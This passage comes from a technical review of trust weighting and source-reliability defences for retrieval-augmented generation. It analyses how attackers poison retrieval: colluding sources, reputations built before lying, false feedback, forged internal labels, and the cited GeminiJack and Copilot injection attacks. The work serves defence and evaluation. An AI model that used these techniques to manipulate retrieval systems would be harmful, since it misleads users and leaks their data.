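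A more reliable method is to estimate from labelled examples how often passages at each similarity are relevant. *Relevance Weighting for Query Independent Evidence* (2005) describes a related method, FLOE, for converting a fixed property of a document into a ranking weight. FLOE learns the shape of the conversion from training data and does not assume that the property is independent of the original score. If the training data contained no attacks, the learned weights would still not account for attackers making unsound passages highly similar to the query.

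Multiplying scores by trust weights favours less trusted sources when the scores are negative, because a smaller weight moves a negative score closer to 0. Cosine similarity can fall below 0, and some rerankers routinely produce negative scores. At a similarity of −0.10, an internal passage with a weight of 0.95 scores −0.095 and an external one with a weight of 0.40 scores −0.04, so the external passage ranks first. Converting scores to probabilities before weighting avoids this.

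Multiplying distances by trust weights favours the less trusted source, because a smaller distance means a better match. If an internal and an external passage both lie at a distance of 0.20 from the query, weights of 0.95 and 0.40 change their distances to 0.19 and 0.08, and the external passage ranks first. The operator should convert distances to similarities before applying the weights.

A trust weight cannot help a passage that the retriever never returned. If the system fetches five passages by similarity and then reorders them, the generator receives the same five whatever their weights. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon therefore fetch three times as many passages as they need, or 15 for a final list of five. An internal passage ranked eighth can then make the final list, but an attacker who fills all 15 places can still keep internal passages out. Parry and colleagues use a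 much larger pool. They apply their quality score to the top 1,000 documents before passing 100 to a second ranking model.

Searching internal and external sources separately is more reliable. If the system takes the best *k* passages from each group, it has every passage that could reach the final top *k* under a multiplication or bonus rule with one weight per group. Any passage ranked below *k* in its group has at least *k* passages ahead of it with the same weight and higher similarity. A final list of five therefore needs only ten candidates, five from each group, however many poisoned passages the external group contains.

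### The case for and against preferring internal sources

The main argument for ranking trusted sources higher is that attackers usually find it harder to write to internal sources. The operator can also apply this preference without judging whether each passage is true, which is often impossible from the text alone. Aegis's screening of incoming text for malicious content stopped none of Karunanidhi's 360 false statements, which contained no hidden instructions and looked like ordinary conversation.

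Internal documents are also the authority on an organisation's own affairs. A company's personnel department sets its leave policy, so an external page that disagrees with the internal documents is probably wrong or out of date. On such questions, favouring internal sources even by a large margin may do little harm.

However, the trust label describes where a passage came from, and Karunanidhi stresses that internal text may be wrong and untrusted text accurate. Internal documents also go out of date. Suppose a new internal page on tax rules has a 95% chance of being correct, and each year a fifth of the correct pages become outdated. After three years the chance is 0.95 × 0.8³, or about 49%. A current external page with a 60% chance of being correct would be the better source, but a fixed weight would still rank the internal page as if it were new. For subjects that change quickly, the operator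 could reduce the weight as a page ages.

A fixed preference for internal sources also makes internal errors harder to correct. With weights of 0.95 for internal sources and 0.40 for external ones, an outdated internal page with a similarity of 0.45 outranks every external page that reports the change. A poisoned passage gets the same advantage if an insider or a compromised account adds it to an internal source.

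Some questions can only be answered from external sources, such as questions about a supplier's new prices or a recent security flaw in another company's software. Internal documents may mention the supplier or the software without answering the question, and a strong preference for internal documents would fill the results with them. Parry and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with their quality score, which tended to help with questions about definitions and exact facts but could favour well-written or authoritative documents that only loosely matched open-ended questions.

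The benefit of ranking by reliability also depends on how much reliability varies within the collection. When Lioma and colleagues reranked results by estimated factuality, average precision rose by up to 17% on uncurated web pages, but changed by between −6% and +1% on news and government documents. They estimated factuality from the text, not the source, but a similar pattern is plausible for trust weights. A collection that the operator has already vetted should contain few unreliable documents to rank lower.

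These objections apply most strongly to using one preference for every question. A company could give its own documents a large margin on leave and expenses, a small one on tax law, and none on other companies' products. The system would then need to identify the subject of each question, and would apply the wrong margin if it misidentified the subject. The operator would also need to estimate how far to trust each source on each subject, which takes more evidence than labelling each source internal or external.

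## Where trust scores come from and how they can be forged

An operator can base a trust weight on a source's past record, or on evidence of who wrote and approved its documents. An attacker can forge a good record by publishing accurate text for a while or arranging false ratings, and can pose as an author or approver by taking over that person's account.

### Comparing answers between sources

If several sources cover the same facts, an operator can estimate each one's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a system called RA-RAG that does this before it goes into use, without anyone checking facts by hand:

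1. The generator answers a set of test questions separately from each source's documents. A second model compares each answer with those documents and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know".
2. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the answer whose sources have the highest total weight wins.
3. Each source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
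4. Each source's new weight is *N* × reliability − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the weights settle.

RA-RAG then answers users' questions by the same weighted vote. In one example, it checked six sources for when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Three had no answer. Two, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, gave November 2018, and one, with an estimated reliability of 0.89, gave the correct date of November 2017. The wrong date has a total weight of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and the correct one has 4.34, so RA-RAG selects the correct date.

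Hwang and colleagues tested the method with nine simulated sources. Reliable sources gave correct information 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10% of the time, and each source had documents on 60% of the questions. The system estimated the weights from 200 questions and answered 1,400 others. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B. Without retrieval, the model answered 25% correctly.

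| Unreliable sources out of nine | Plain RAG | RobustRAG | Equal votes per source | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 46% | 46% | 63% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 20% | 33% | 56% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a version given each source's true reliability. It also gave reasonable reliability estimates for three real sources. Two were politicians whose claims the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and the third was an X account that posts breaking news. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with true values of 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The system checked the claims against Google News results, which may have included published fact-checks of the same claims. It was less accurate on the news account's posts because fewer other sources had covered such recent events.

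### When sources agree on a falsehood

RA-RAG's success against seven unreliable sources out of nine depends on each unreliable source in the test having picked its false answer independently from a list of nine. On an average question, the correct answer received 0.6 × (2 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) = 1.5 votes before weighting, and each false answer received about 0.43. If the seven sources had all given the same false answer, it would have received about 3.8 votes.

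Suppose two honest sources and three run by an attacker answer every test question, and the attacker's sources all give the same false answer to each one. The false answer wins each vote by three to two. The attacker's sources then have a reliability of 1 and a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4, while the honest ones have a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Repeating the steps leaves these values unchanged, because the false answers now win by a larger margin.

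An attacker may not need to control a majority of all sources, because only sources with documents on a question can vote on it. If five honest sources each cover 60% of the questions, an average of three vote on each question, so four colluding sources that cover every question would usually outvote them.

An attacker can act less conspicuously by publishing accurate text on everything except the targeted question. If there are nine sources and the attacker's gets 98% of the test questions right, its weight is 9 × 0.98 − 1 = 7.82. An honest source that gets 80% right has a weight of 6.2, so the attacker's source would beat one honest source on the targeted question but lose to two. More test questions would help little, because even a source with no errors in 200 questions could plausibly be wrong up to about 1.5% of the time, and the attacker may want to lie about only one question in thousands.

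RA-RAG's main way of saving computation makes this strategy more effective. It goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops once four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the average number of generator calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. But an attacker with four highly rated sources could supply all four answers, regardless of what the other 996 sources contain.

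Without the check in step 1, a source with almost no relevant content could also earn a good rating, because the generator can answer correctly using facts it learned in training. In one test, Llama 3 answered 26% of questions correctly when the retrieved documents were irrelevant. The check cut this to 4%.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable source may suddenly spread false information, for example after someone hacks its account. RA-RAG calculates source weights in advance, so the source would keep its old weight until the next update. They also note that the method is hard to use on specialised subjects, which have few sources to compare.

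### Feedback on past answers

A system can update its trust scores continuously if users report whether its answers were correct. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to sources that keep their documents on their own servers. Every source starts with a reliability score of 10. After each answer that the retrieved documents support, the system estimates how much each document contributed. It adds that amount to the score of the document's source if the answer was correct and subtracts it if the answer was wrong.

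One way to estimate a sentence's contribution is to generate answers with and without it and measure how much the answer changes. This works without knowing the correct answer. The other method measures how much the sentence reduces a model's uncertainty about the correct answer, so that answer must be known.

The ranking formula is a weighted sum like Li and Chen's, but it uses the source's score instead of a trust value for each document. A second score, which measures how often the generator uses a source's documents, affects which sources receive the question.

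Lu and colleagues tested the system with six sources at damage levels from 0% to 100%. In one version, all sources had the same documents, but random words replaced a share of the correct ones. In the other, each source had different documents, some damaged and some not. The table gives the share of correct answers after 500 warm-up questions. Where it gives two figures, the first is for the method that does not need correct answers.

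| Generator | Damage | One shared index, no scores | With reliability scores | Undamaged documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | words, same documents | 30.6% | 42.7% / 49.9% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | documents, different for each source | 28.7% | 30.6% / 29.9% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | words, same documents | 37.4% | 46.6% / 43.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | documents, different for each source | 34.4% | 37.4% / 37.2% | 49.0% |

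The scores helped considerably when every source covered the same questions, because the system could switch to a cleaner copy. They helped much less when each source had its own documents. Lu and colleagues explain that the system then favoured irrelevant documents from reliable sources, which is the same problem that a large trust bonus causes. The second setup is probably closer to ordinary use, since most real sources have different documents.

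An attacker can exploit the cumulative score by giving correct answers first. Suppose a source starts with a score of 10 and gains 0.3 for each correct answer. After 200 correct answers, its score is 70. If the source then turns malicious and loses 0.3 for each reported wrong answer, it takes 234 of them to bring the score down to zero.

Multiplying the old score by 0.98 before each update would limit this effect. The score could then never settle above 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = 15, and 35 reported wrong answers would bring it from 15 to below zero. However, a source caught lying could also recover its reputation sooner. Neither version stops a source that lies only about a rarely asked question, because correct answers to other questions keep its score high.

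Early ratings have a disproportionate effect because the system rescales reliability scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. If a single good rating raises one source to 10.3 while the other five are still at 10, that source receives the full bonus.

An attacker could manipulate trust scores more directly through false feedback, using many user accounts to approve answers based on poisoned documents and report correct answers from competing sources as wrong. Honest users may also approve false answers, since people usually ask questions they cannot answer themselves. The experiments by Lu and colleagues do not cover false feedback, because they damaged the documents but left the feedback accurate.

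The blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite, protects the scores after someone submits them. Each source signs a summary of the question and the current scores, and a program on the blockchain checks the signatures before it records an update. This ties each update to a question that the sources received, and anyone can audit the history later. But the program records new scores without recalculating them, and it cannot detect dishonest ratings. Cost would also be a weak deterrent, since Lu and colleagues estimate 1.1 to 2.6 US cents per update, or $11 to $26 to record 1,000 false ratings.

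### Spreading ratings to related documents

Users rate only a small share of a large collection. Li and Chen therefore use links between documents to estimate trust for the ones nobody has rated. They link documents from the same source, and use a language model to detect pairs that support or contradict each other. Each document gets a trust score between 0 and 1. The system chooses the scores that minimise the sum of these penalties:

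- for two documents that support each other or share a source: *w* × (trust₁ − trust₂)²
- for two that contradict each other: *w* × (trust₁ + trust₂ − 1)²
- for a rated document: (trust − rating)², where the rating is close to 1 for reliable and close to 0 for unreliable

Here *w* is the confidence in the link, between 0 and 1. Suppose *w* is 1, and poisoned passage B contradicts honest passage A and comes from the same source as poisoned passage C. If a user rates A as reliable, trust scores of 1 for A and 0 for B and C make every penalty zero, so one rating exposes both poisoned passages. If an attacker instead rates A as unreliable, A's score becomes 0 and the scores for B and C become 1.

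A correct rating of another passage may not repair the damage. If another user rates C as unreliable, the scores settle at 0.25 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.25 for C, so B still has a higher trust score than the honest passage.

Li and Chen prove that a rating's influence has an upper limit, which shrinks by a constant factor with each additional link in the graph. If that factor is 0.5, the limit for a document four links away is an eighth of the limit for a direct neighbour. An attacker would therefore gain most by rating documents close to the target.

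Li and Chen tested 300 questions from each of three question sets. For half of the questions, they added contradictory documents written with PoisonedRAG's method. They rated 30% of the documents. The next table combines results for MS MARCO and Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator.

| Method | Answers containing the correct text | Factual documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
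| No trust scores | 31% | 51% |
| Ratings applied only to the rated documents | 36% | 62% |
| Ratings spread through support and contradiction | 44% | 79% |
| Ratings also spread through shared sources | 49% | 92% |

The third row is the best evidence for the method. These two question sets do not record sources, so Li and Chen simulated the sources and put factual and contradictory documents in separate groups. One rating could then be enough to tell whether a whole group was factual or contradictory. On a shared site with both legitimate and poisoned documents, the same links would pass trust from the legitimate documents to the poisoned ones. An attacker could exploit this by adding a page to a site with a good reputation.

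The method still improved answers when 40% of the ratings were wrong. However, those errors were not concentrated on documents related to one target, whereas an attacker's would be.

An attacker can also influence the scores by adding documents that agree with each other. Before applying ratings, the system gives each document a starting score based on the number of supporting links minus the number of contradicting ones. If five poisoned passages support one another and contradict two honest ones that support each other, each poisoned passage has a total of 4 − 2 = 2, and each honest one has 1 − 5 = −4. If nobody rates these passages, the poisoned ones can keep their lead.

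The number of comparisons also grows roughly with the square of the number of documents. Li and Chen took about 18 minutes to compare every pair of documents in their largest collection, which had 1,037. At the same speed, a million documents would take about 32 years, so an operator of a large collection would have to compare only documents on similar subjects. The attacker could then try to influence which documents the system compares.

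### Signing documents

Digital signatures provide evidence of authorship without relying on past answers. The author's software calculates a hash of the document and signs it with a private key. When someone adds the document to the collection, the system checks the signature with the author's public key. It rejects the document if the text has changed since signing or if the key does not belong to an approved author.

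To pass a signature check, an attacker must steal a key, take over the account that uses it, or persuade an approved author to sign the text. That is much harder than publishing a web page, but a dishonest employee may already have a valid key. The signature proves which key signed the text and that the wording has not changed, but not that the text is true.

An employee with signing rights could, for example, change the annual leave allowance on a personnel page from 25 days to 20 and sign the result. The wording would be nearly the same, so a filter that compares embeddings would probably miss the change. Software could extract the number and compare it with other documents. If the staff handbook and the standard contract both give 25 days, the system can hold the new page until someone confirms the change.

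This comparison works only if the documents are independent. If the handbook and the contract both take the number from one database, an attacker who changes it there changes it in both documents. The operator can also check the timing of a change. If the company normally changes its leave policy in January, a change in June is a reason for review, though it may be genuine.

A signature remains valid after the document goes out of date, so an attacker could add last year's leave policy again, unchanged, and it would pass the signature check. To prevent this, the operator needs a record of each document's current version.

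The system must also protect the result of the check. It normally verifies a whole document, splits it into passages and stores a trust label with each one. Anyone who can edit the database directly could change that label or insert an unchecked passage.

### What counts as internal

A company's own index often includes incoming email, customer tickets, shared documents and uploaded files, any of which outsiders may have written. Many operators would still treat everything in it as internal.

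Habler and colleagues cite two demonstrated attacks on assistants that search workplace content. The security company Zenity Labs used a single document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot confidently give false information chosen by the attacker. Noma Security found an attack called GeminiJack, in which hidden instructions in one shared Google document caused Google's Gemini search to leak months of private emails and documents. The victim didn't have to click on anything.

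A single document would pass a source cap in either case. If the operator assigned trust by storage location, the document could also receive a bonus meant for the company's own staff. With the weights of 0.95 and 0.40 above, a poisoned email labelled internal would outrank every external passage even at a similarity of 0.50.

GeminiJack also shows the limits of trust ranking. A correct label might have kept the shared document out of the results, but once the assistant had read it, the damage depended on which files the assistant could open and where it could send information.

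| Item in the company's index | Who may have written it | What could justify a higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | anyone who knows the address | a verified sender whom the operator trusts on the subject |
| Customer ticket | any customer | a staff member's written confirmation of the facts |
| Shared document | anyone with editing access, including outside partners | an edit history that shows only vetted authors |
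| Uploaded file | someone other than the person who uploaded it | approval by a qualified employee |
| Automatic summary | the authors of the texts it summarises | approval, or vetted authors for every text used |

Verifying the sender of an email establishes only who sent it. A supplier may be a good source on its own prices but a poor one on the customer's leave policy. The sender may also be forwarding someone else's text.

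Automatic summaries can make external text look internal. Suppose an assistant summarises two staff documents, each with a trust weight of 0.95, and a customer's email with a weight of 0.40, then saves the summary in the company wiki. If the system assigns weights by location, anything the summary took from the email now has a weight of 0.95. A safer rule gives the summary the lowest weight among its inputs, 0.40, until an employee has checked it. This is stricter than necessary when the email contributed nothing, but the system does not have to trace each sentence to its origin.

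### What to base a trust label on

An internal label should depend on facts the operator can verify: who wrote the text, which version someone reviewed, and who can change it. Storage location is a useful substitute only when the location enforces controls on authorship, review and editing, as a folder with a few vetted editors and compulsory review might.

A system should identify a text's author from the login that created it, because an attacker can type any name into a document's author field. An attacker can also write a false label into the passage itself, which matters especially if the system shows trust scores to the generator. Li and Chen show the generator these scores, and in one test this raised the share of answers containing the correct text from 41% to 46%. Such a system needs to keep its own labels separate from the document's text.

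The review should apply to one exact version of the page, which the system can identify by its hash. When someone edits the page, the new version should not carry the label until a reviewer approves it. Otherwise an attacker could submit a harmless page for approval and insert the false claim afterwards. The system can keep using the last approved version in the meantime, although this delays genuine corrections.

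If employees make 1,000 edits a week and each review takes five minutes, the operator needs about 83 hours a week to review every edit. It may be more practical to require review only for pages on subjects such as payments, medicine and security, and to give other pages a smaller trust bonus.

For pages whose edits are not reviewed, the trust weight should reflect everyone who can edit them. Suppose 40 vetted employees and three outside contractors can change a page. If the operator does not trust the contractors to write internal documents, the page should not have the full internal weight, even if an employee made the latest edit. Removing the contractors' editing rights would prevent them from making further changes, but someone would still need to check their earlier edits.

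The operator also needs a way to withdraw labels. If an attacker takes over an employee's account on Monday and the company discovers it on Thursday, every passage written or approved from that account in between needs a lower weight until someone checks it. The system can find those passages quickly only if it stored the author, reviewer and version with each one. If it stored only an "internal" tag, the operator would have to search the collection by hand or stop trusting all internal documents.

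## How trust weighting has been tested

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon ran the most direct test of fixed trust weights, using their own source-type weights under attack. They built a collection of 120 health documents, including ten adversarial ones that matched the test questions but made misleading or false medical claims. All ten had the source type "user-generated" (weight 0.40) or "AI-generated" (0.30). Peer-reviewed papers (0.95) and government pages (0.90) had the highest weights, with news, organisations' reports and blogs in between.

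The test used ten questions, two on each of five medical topics. Precision at 5 is the share of the top five results that are relevant, and here a document counted as relevant if it matched the question's topic.

| Measure | Similarity only | With source weights |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| nDCG | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| Adversarial share of the top five | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Across the 50 places in ten lists of five documents, the weights raised the number of relevant documents from 24 to 36 but lowered the number of adversarial ones only from 16 to 14. The adversarial share fell for four questions and stayed the same for four. For the other two, one on cancer screening and one on treatment efficacy, it doubled from 0.20 to 0.40. Every list still contained at least one adversarial document.

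### Why precision improved more than security

Precision rises whenever a relevant document replaces an irrelevant one. If the trusted sources hold most of the relevant documents, a trust weight improves precision even when no one has attacked the collection.

The 12 extra relevant documents probably came from reordering honest ones. For the last four questions, precision with the weights was 0.80 and the adversarial share averaged 0.25. These add up to more than 1, so the precision test either left out the adversarial documents or counted some of them as relevant. A further experiment suggests that it left them out. In that experiment, the system adjusted its weights after each question and penalised the source type of any adversarial document in the top five, but the weights for user-generated and AI-generated text never changed.

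Lowering an adversarial document's score removes it from the top five only if at least five other candidates then score higher. If the document has a similarity of 0.80 and a weight of 0.40, its score is 0.32, and a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity above 0.34 will rank higher. But if only four of the 15 candidates score above 0.32, the adversarial document still ranks fifth. A collection of 120 documents on five topics may often have too few trusted candidates to displace it.

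The weights can also help an adversarial document by pushing honest documents from lower-weighted sources below it. An honest document of unknown origin (weight 0.35) with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.28. A user-generated adversarial document with a similarity of 0.75 scores 0.30 and moves ahead of it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that this kind of displacement caused the two increases.

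They also tried an optional smoothing step, which raises a document's weight based on its three nearest neighbours. Each neighbour adds a tenth of its own weight, multiplied by its similarity to the document. If a user-generated document has three peer-reviewed neighbours at a similarity of 0.80, its weight rises from 0.40 to 0.63. A peer-reviewed document can rise only from 0.95 to the maximum of 1.00. Its weight therefore falls from 2.4 times that of the user-generated document to 1.6 times, which rewards an attacker for imitating trusted text. In the experiment, smoothing matched or slightly improved on plain weighting for most questions, but its overall effect was marginal.

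### Other weights and false labels

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon repeated the precision test on four of the questions, varying the gap between the highest and lowest weights. Without weights, precision on these questions was 0.50.

| Gap between highest and lowest weight | Precision at 5 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 (main test) | 0.80 |
| 0.89 | 0.80 |

They conclude that the main setting is not a fragile choice, but this applies only to precision because the comparison leaves out the adversarial share. The four questions give 20 places in total, so the gain at the smallest gap is one more relevant document. A rule that only breaks near-ties uses a gap much smaller than that.

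They also gave adversarial documents false high-trust source labels and found that this made the documents harder to suppress. This follows from the formula, because relabelling a document from "user-generated" to "peer-reviewed" multiplies its score by 2.375.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that they did not check the weights against an independent measure of credibility. With ten questions, they ran no significance tests, and they call the results exploratory. They also say some success was to be expected, because they had assigned every adversarial document to a low-trust source type.

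### When the label identifies the poison

Many tests of trust weighting are limited by how the experimenter assigns sources to documents. If every poisoned document gets an untrusted source, the source label alone separates poisoned documents from honest ones. The result is then weak evidence of how the defence would perform when some poisoned documents come from trusted sources or some honest ones come from untrusted sources.

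Three of the four attacks in Kumar and Sahaym's experiment do not specify a source, so the researchers assigned the sources themselves. They then ranked documents by source alone and got an AUROC of 1.000, a perfect ranking. They therefore do not count any of their trust results as evidence of detection.

Their figures show how impressive a leaked label can look. Their filter estimates the probability that a passage is poisoned and removes the passage if the estimate reaches

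threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + *h* × *b*)

Here *h* is how many times worse it is to miss a poisoned passage than to remove an honest one, and *b* reflects the source's record. The value of *b* is 1 for a new source, as low as 0.25 for one with a good record, and as high as 20 for one with a bad record. With *h* = 1, the threshold is 0.50 for a new source, 0.80 for the best record and 0.05 for the worst.

The table compares the filter without and with source records, on some of the altered passages from their tests of content filters.

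| Poisoned passages | AUROC | Miss rate at the filter's own threshold | Miss rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, question deleted | 0.990 / 0.997 | 11.8% / 8.6% | 4.3% / 0.9% |
| Medical, padded with honest sentences | 0.880 / 0.993 | 98.3% / 97.9% | 57.0% / 4.4% |
| Medical, padded with shuffled words | 0.953 / 0.998 | 98.6% / 98.2% | 32.1% / 1.4% |

The improvement in the last column, where source records appear to almost solve the padding problem, comes from a label that matched the poisoned passages perfectly. Even with that label, the filter missed about 98% of the padded passages at its own threshold, probably because padding had pushed their estimated probabilities so close to 0 that they fell below even a lower threshold.

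In a test where the attacker rewrote passages to evade the filter, the filter missed 96.6% of them while using source records. When the attacker's source had first built up a good record, the filter missed all of them.

Kumar and Sahaym also simulated how long a good record lasts. If the system starts by assuming that 34.3% of documents are poisoned, a source with a long clean record loses its advantage only after reviewers confirm 19 poisoned documents in a row. If the system assumes 5%, it takes three. A source that mixes honest and poisoned documents keeps a better-than-neutral record in the long run if fewer than 11.5% of its reviewed documents are poisoned, or fewer than 1.3% under the 5% assumption. The 5% assumption is also harder on honest sources. If reviewers wrongly marked 2% of an honest source's documents as poisoned, it would end up with a bad record.

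An experimenter can use AUROC to measure how well a source label alone separates poisoned documents from honest ones. For a label with two values, the AUROC is the average of the share of poisoned documents labelled external and the share of honest documents labelled internal. If every poisoned document is external and 60% of honest ones are internal, the AUROC is 0.80. If a fifth of the poisoned documents are labelled internal instead, it falls to 0.70. Publishing this figure beside the defence's own score would show how much the defence improves on the label alone. In the RA-RAG test, a document's source revealed less about whether the document was false, because even the unreliable simulated sources were right 10% of the time.

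Another option is to calculate trust from the documents. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, score credibility from a network of citations, some explicit and some inferred by a language model, and adjust the scores for age and author. They report better accuracy under poisoning on MS MARCO. The test can still be circular if no other document in it cites the poisoned ones, because their low scores then follow from the set-up. A more demanding test would let the attacker plant documents that cite one another.

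### A test at equal distance

None of these experiments isolates the claim that an internal passage is the better choice when an external one is equally close to the question. There seems to be no published test of that claim. An operator could run one on the system's own collection:

1. Take questions from the logs and find pairs of passages, one internal and one external, whose similarities to the question differ by at most 0.005.
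2. Remove the labels and ask a qualified reviewer which passage is right.
3. Run the system on each pair with the true labels, then with the labels swapped and the text unchanged.
4. Repeat the test with 5%, 10% and 25% of the labels wrong.
5. Raise the external passage's similarity in small steps to find where the preference stops having an effect.

Step 2 avoids the circularity because the experimenter does not decide in advance which source is right. It also provides the most important number. A ranking rule that breaks ties by source always follows the label, so swapping labels adds no new information about the ranking. The open questions are how often the internal passage is right and whether the generator's answer follows the order of the passages.

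If the internal passage is right in a share *c* of pairs and a share *m* of pairs have swapped labels, the rule puts the right passage first in a share *c*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*)*m*:

| Pairs with swapped labels | Internal passage right in 90% of pairs | Internal passage right in 60% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 82% | 58% |
| 25% | 70% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points when the true figure is 90% and about 7 when it is 60%. A collection where the internal passage is right only 60% of the time would need more pairs to show that the preference helps at all.

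The formula assumes random labelling errors, but attackers cause errors that favour them. If an attacker gets a poisoned passage labelled internal, both passages in the pair have that label and are ranked by similarity alone. A slightly closer poisoned passage then always ranks first. The test should therefore include false labels on poisoned passages as a separate condition.

Pairs from the logs may contain few attacks or internal errors, so the operator would need to add constructed cases:

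| Case | Internal passage | External passage | Answer should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attack | correct | poisoned | internal |
| Outdated page | out of date | correct | external |
| Inside attack | poisoned | correct | external |
| Gap in the internal collection | on the subject, but no answer | correct | external |
| Attack on a gap | on the subject, but no answer | poisoned | neither |

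Poisoned and honest passages should not differ systematically in length or style, or the generator may respond to those differences instead. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends varying a source's authority separately from how persuasively its claim is written. It also recommends reporting false switches, which are changes in the answer that the evidence does not justify. A CorruptRAG passage would work well as the persuasive version of a claim.

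The operator should measure attack success rate and the share of correct answers separately for each case, because a single average could obscure a large loss on questions that only external sources answer. Suppose the trust weight prevents 40 wrong answers per 100 attacked questions but loses eight correct answers per 100 questions that only external sources answer. If those make up 30% of all questions, the weight loses 2.4 correct answers per 100 questions overall. It then does more good than harm only if attackers target more than 6% of all questions, assuming that a manipulated answer is no more harmful than an ordinary wrong one.

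### Whether generators use source labels

Ranking a trusted passage first doesn't guarantee that the generator will follow it, so some systems also show the generator where each passage came from. Models differ greatly in how much this information changes their answers.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better record of past accuracy. In one prompt they asked the model which source had the better record, and in a separate one they asked which claim it supported. They then swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved with them, in percentage points. A score of 100 means that the choices always followed the better record, and 0 means that the swap made no difference. These are results from the 300 most closely matched scenarios:

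| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All six models could read the records, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use them when choosing. An operator could therefore gain or lose the benefit of source labels just by changing the generator. The scenarios are artificial and state each record plainly, so the effects may be smaller in a RAG system with long passages.

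In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Both facts in a pair were equally plausible, and the models could not know the answer from training. Schuster and colleagues compared each answer's probability with and without source labels. Overall, the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. However, repeated claims can outweigh a source label.

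That order reversed when the prompt contained the social media claim twice and the government claim once. The average change was 34 percentage points when two users made the claim, 30 when the same user's text appeared twice, and only 6 when a single copy carried both users' names. The models were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people making the claim. Removing copies before the generator reads the passages would help, although the experiment did not test reworded copies like PoisonedRAG's.

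Asking the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original order. Fine-tuning one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and giving it a similar instruction reduced the effect of repetition by 78–79%.

A generator can also rely too much on trust labels. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, swapped "high trust" and "low trust" labels on the evidence for 1,584 claims without changing the evidence. They argue that labels should affect a fact-checker's confidence and its decision to search further, while the verdict should depend on the evidence. Confidence and search changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed 4–23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models and 16–50% of those from Veri-R1, a model trained for fact-checking.

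Many of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which an operator might accept as caution, but in the main test 13–40% were reversals between "supports" and "refutes". Su and colleagues count any change of verdict as an error, whereas an operator who uses trust to settle conflicts wants some verdicts to change. The two aims are compatible if the system uses the label only when the passages conflict and their content does not settle the question.

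Models also prefer some familiar sources to others, and these preferences may compete with the operator's labels. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models items with the same meaning but different source names in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* Some preferences were sensible, such as choosing a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health and 19% when it was about computer vision. But the models also tended to treat similar-looking names and web addresses alike, so an attacker could benefit by imitating a respected name.

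Models can choose a worse match because it comes from a source they prefer. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models as agents that search for products, hotels or papers. The agents chose an item from a preferred source about two-thirds of the time even when it met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured source. Hiding the source weakened the preference, and putting a preferred source's name on an item made the agents choose it more often. An operator could replace source names with the system's own verified labels so that familiar names don't influence the choice.

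Some evidence suggests that a label forged in a passage's text could work. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models followed a wrong answer more often when the prompt gave its source a higher past accuracy. An answer from a lookup tool was also persuasive, but for most models, a user's claim that the tool had returned that answer was nearly as persuasive. A poisoned passage that claims to quote an official database might have a similar effect.

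Instructions on how to use labels have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues added an explicit rule for weighing evidence to a structured record of the sources. This increased the effect of past accuracy by 39 and 47 percentage points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, but a smaller Qwen model showed no comparable change. When Su and colleagues stated their rule in the prompt, models changed their verdicts more often in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly by declining to decide. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that even a prompt listing the exact statistical checks to run made models sceptical of sources in general, not just the flawed ones. Operators who add such instructions should therefore check that the generator still accepts correct passages from external sources.

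## Using the three defences together

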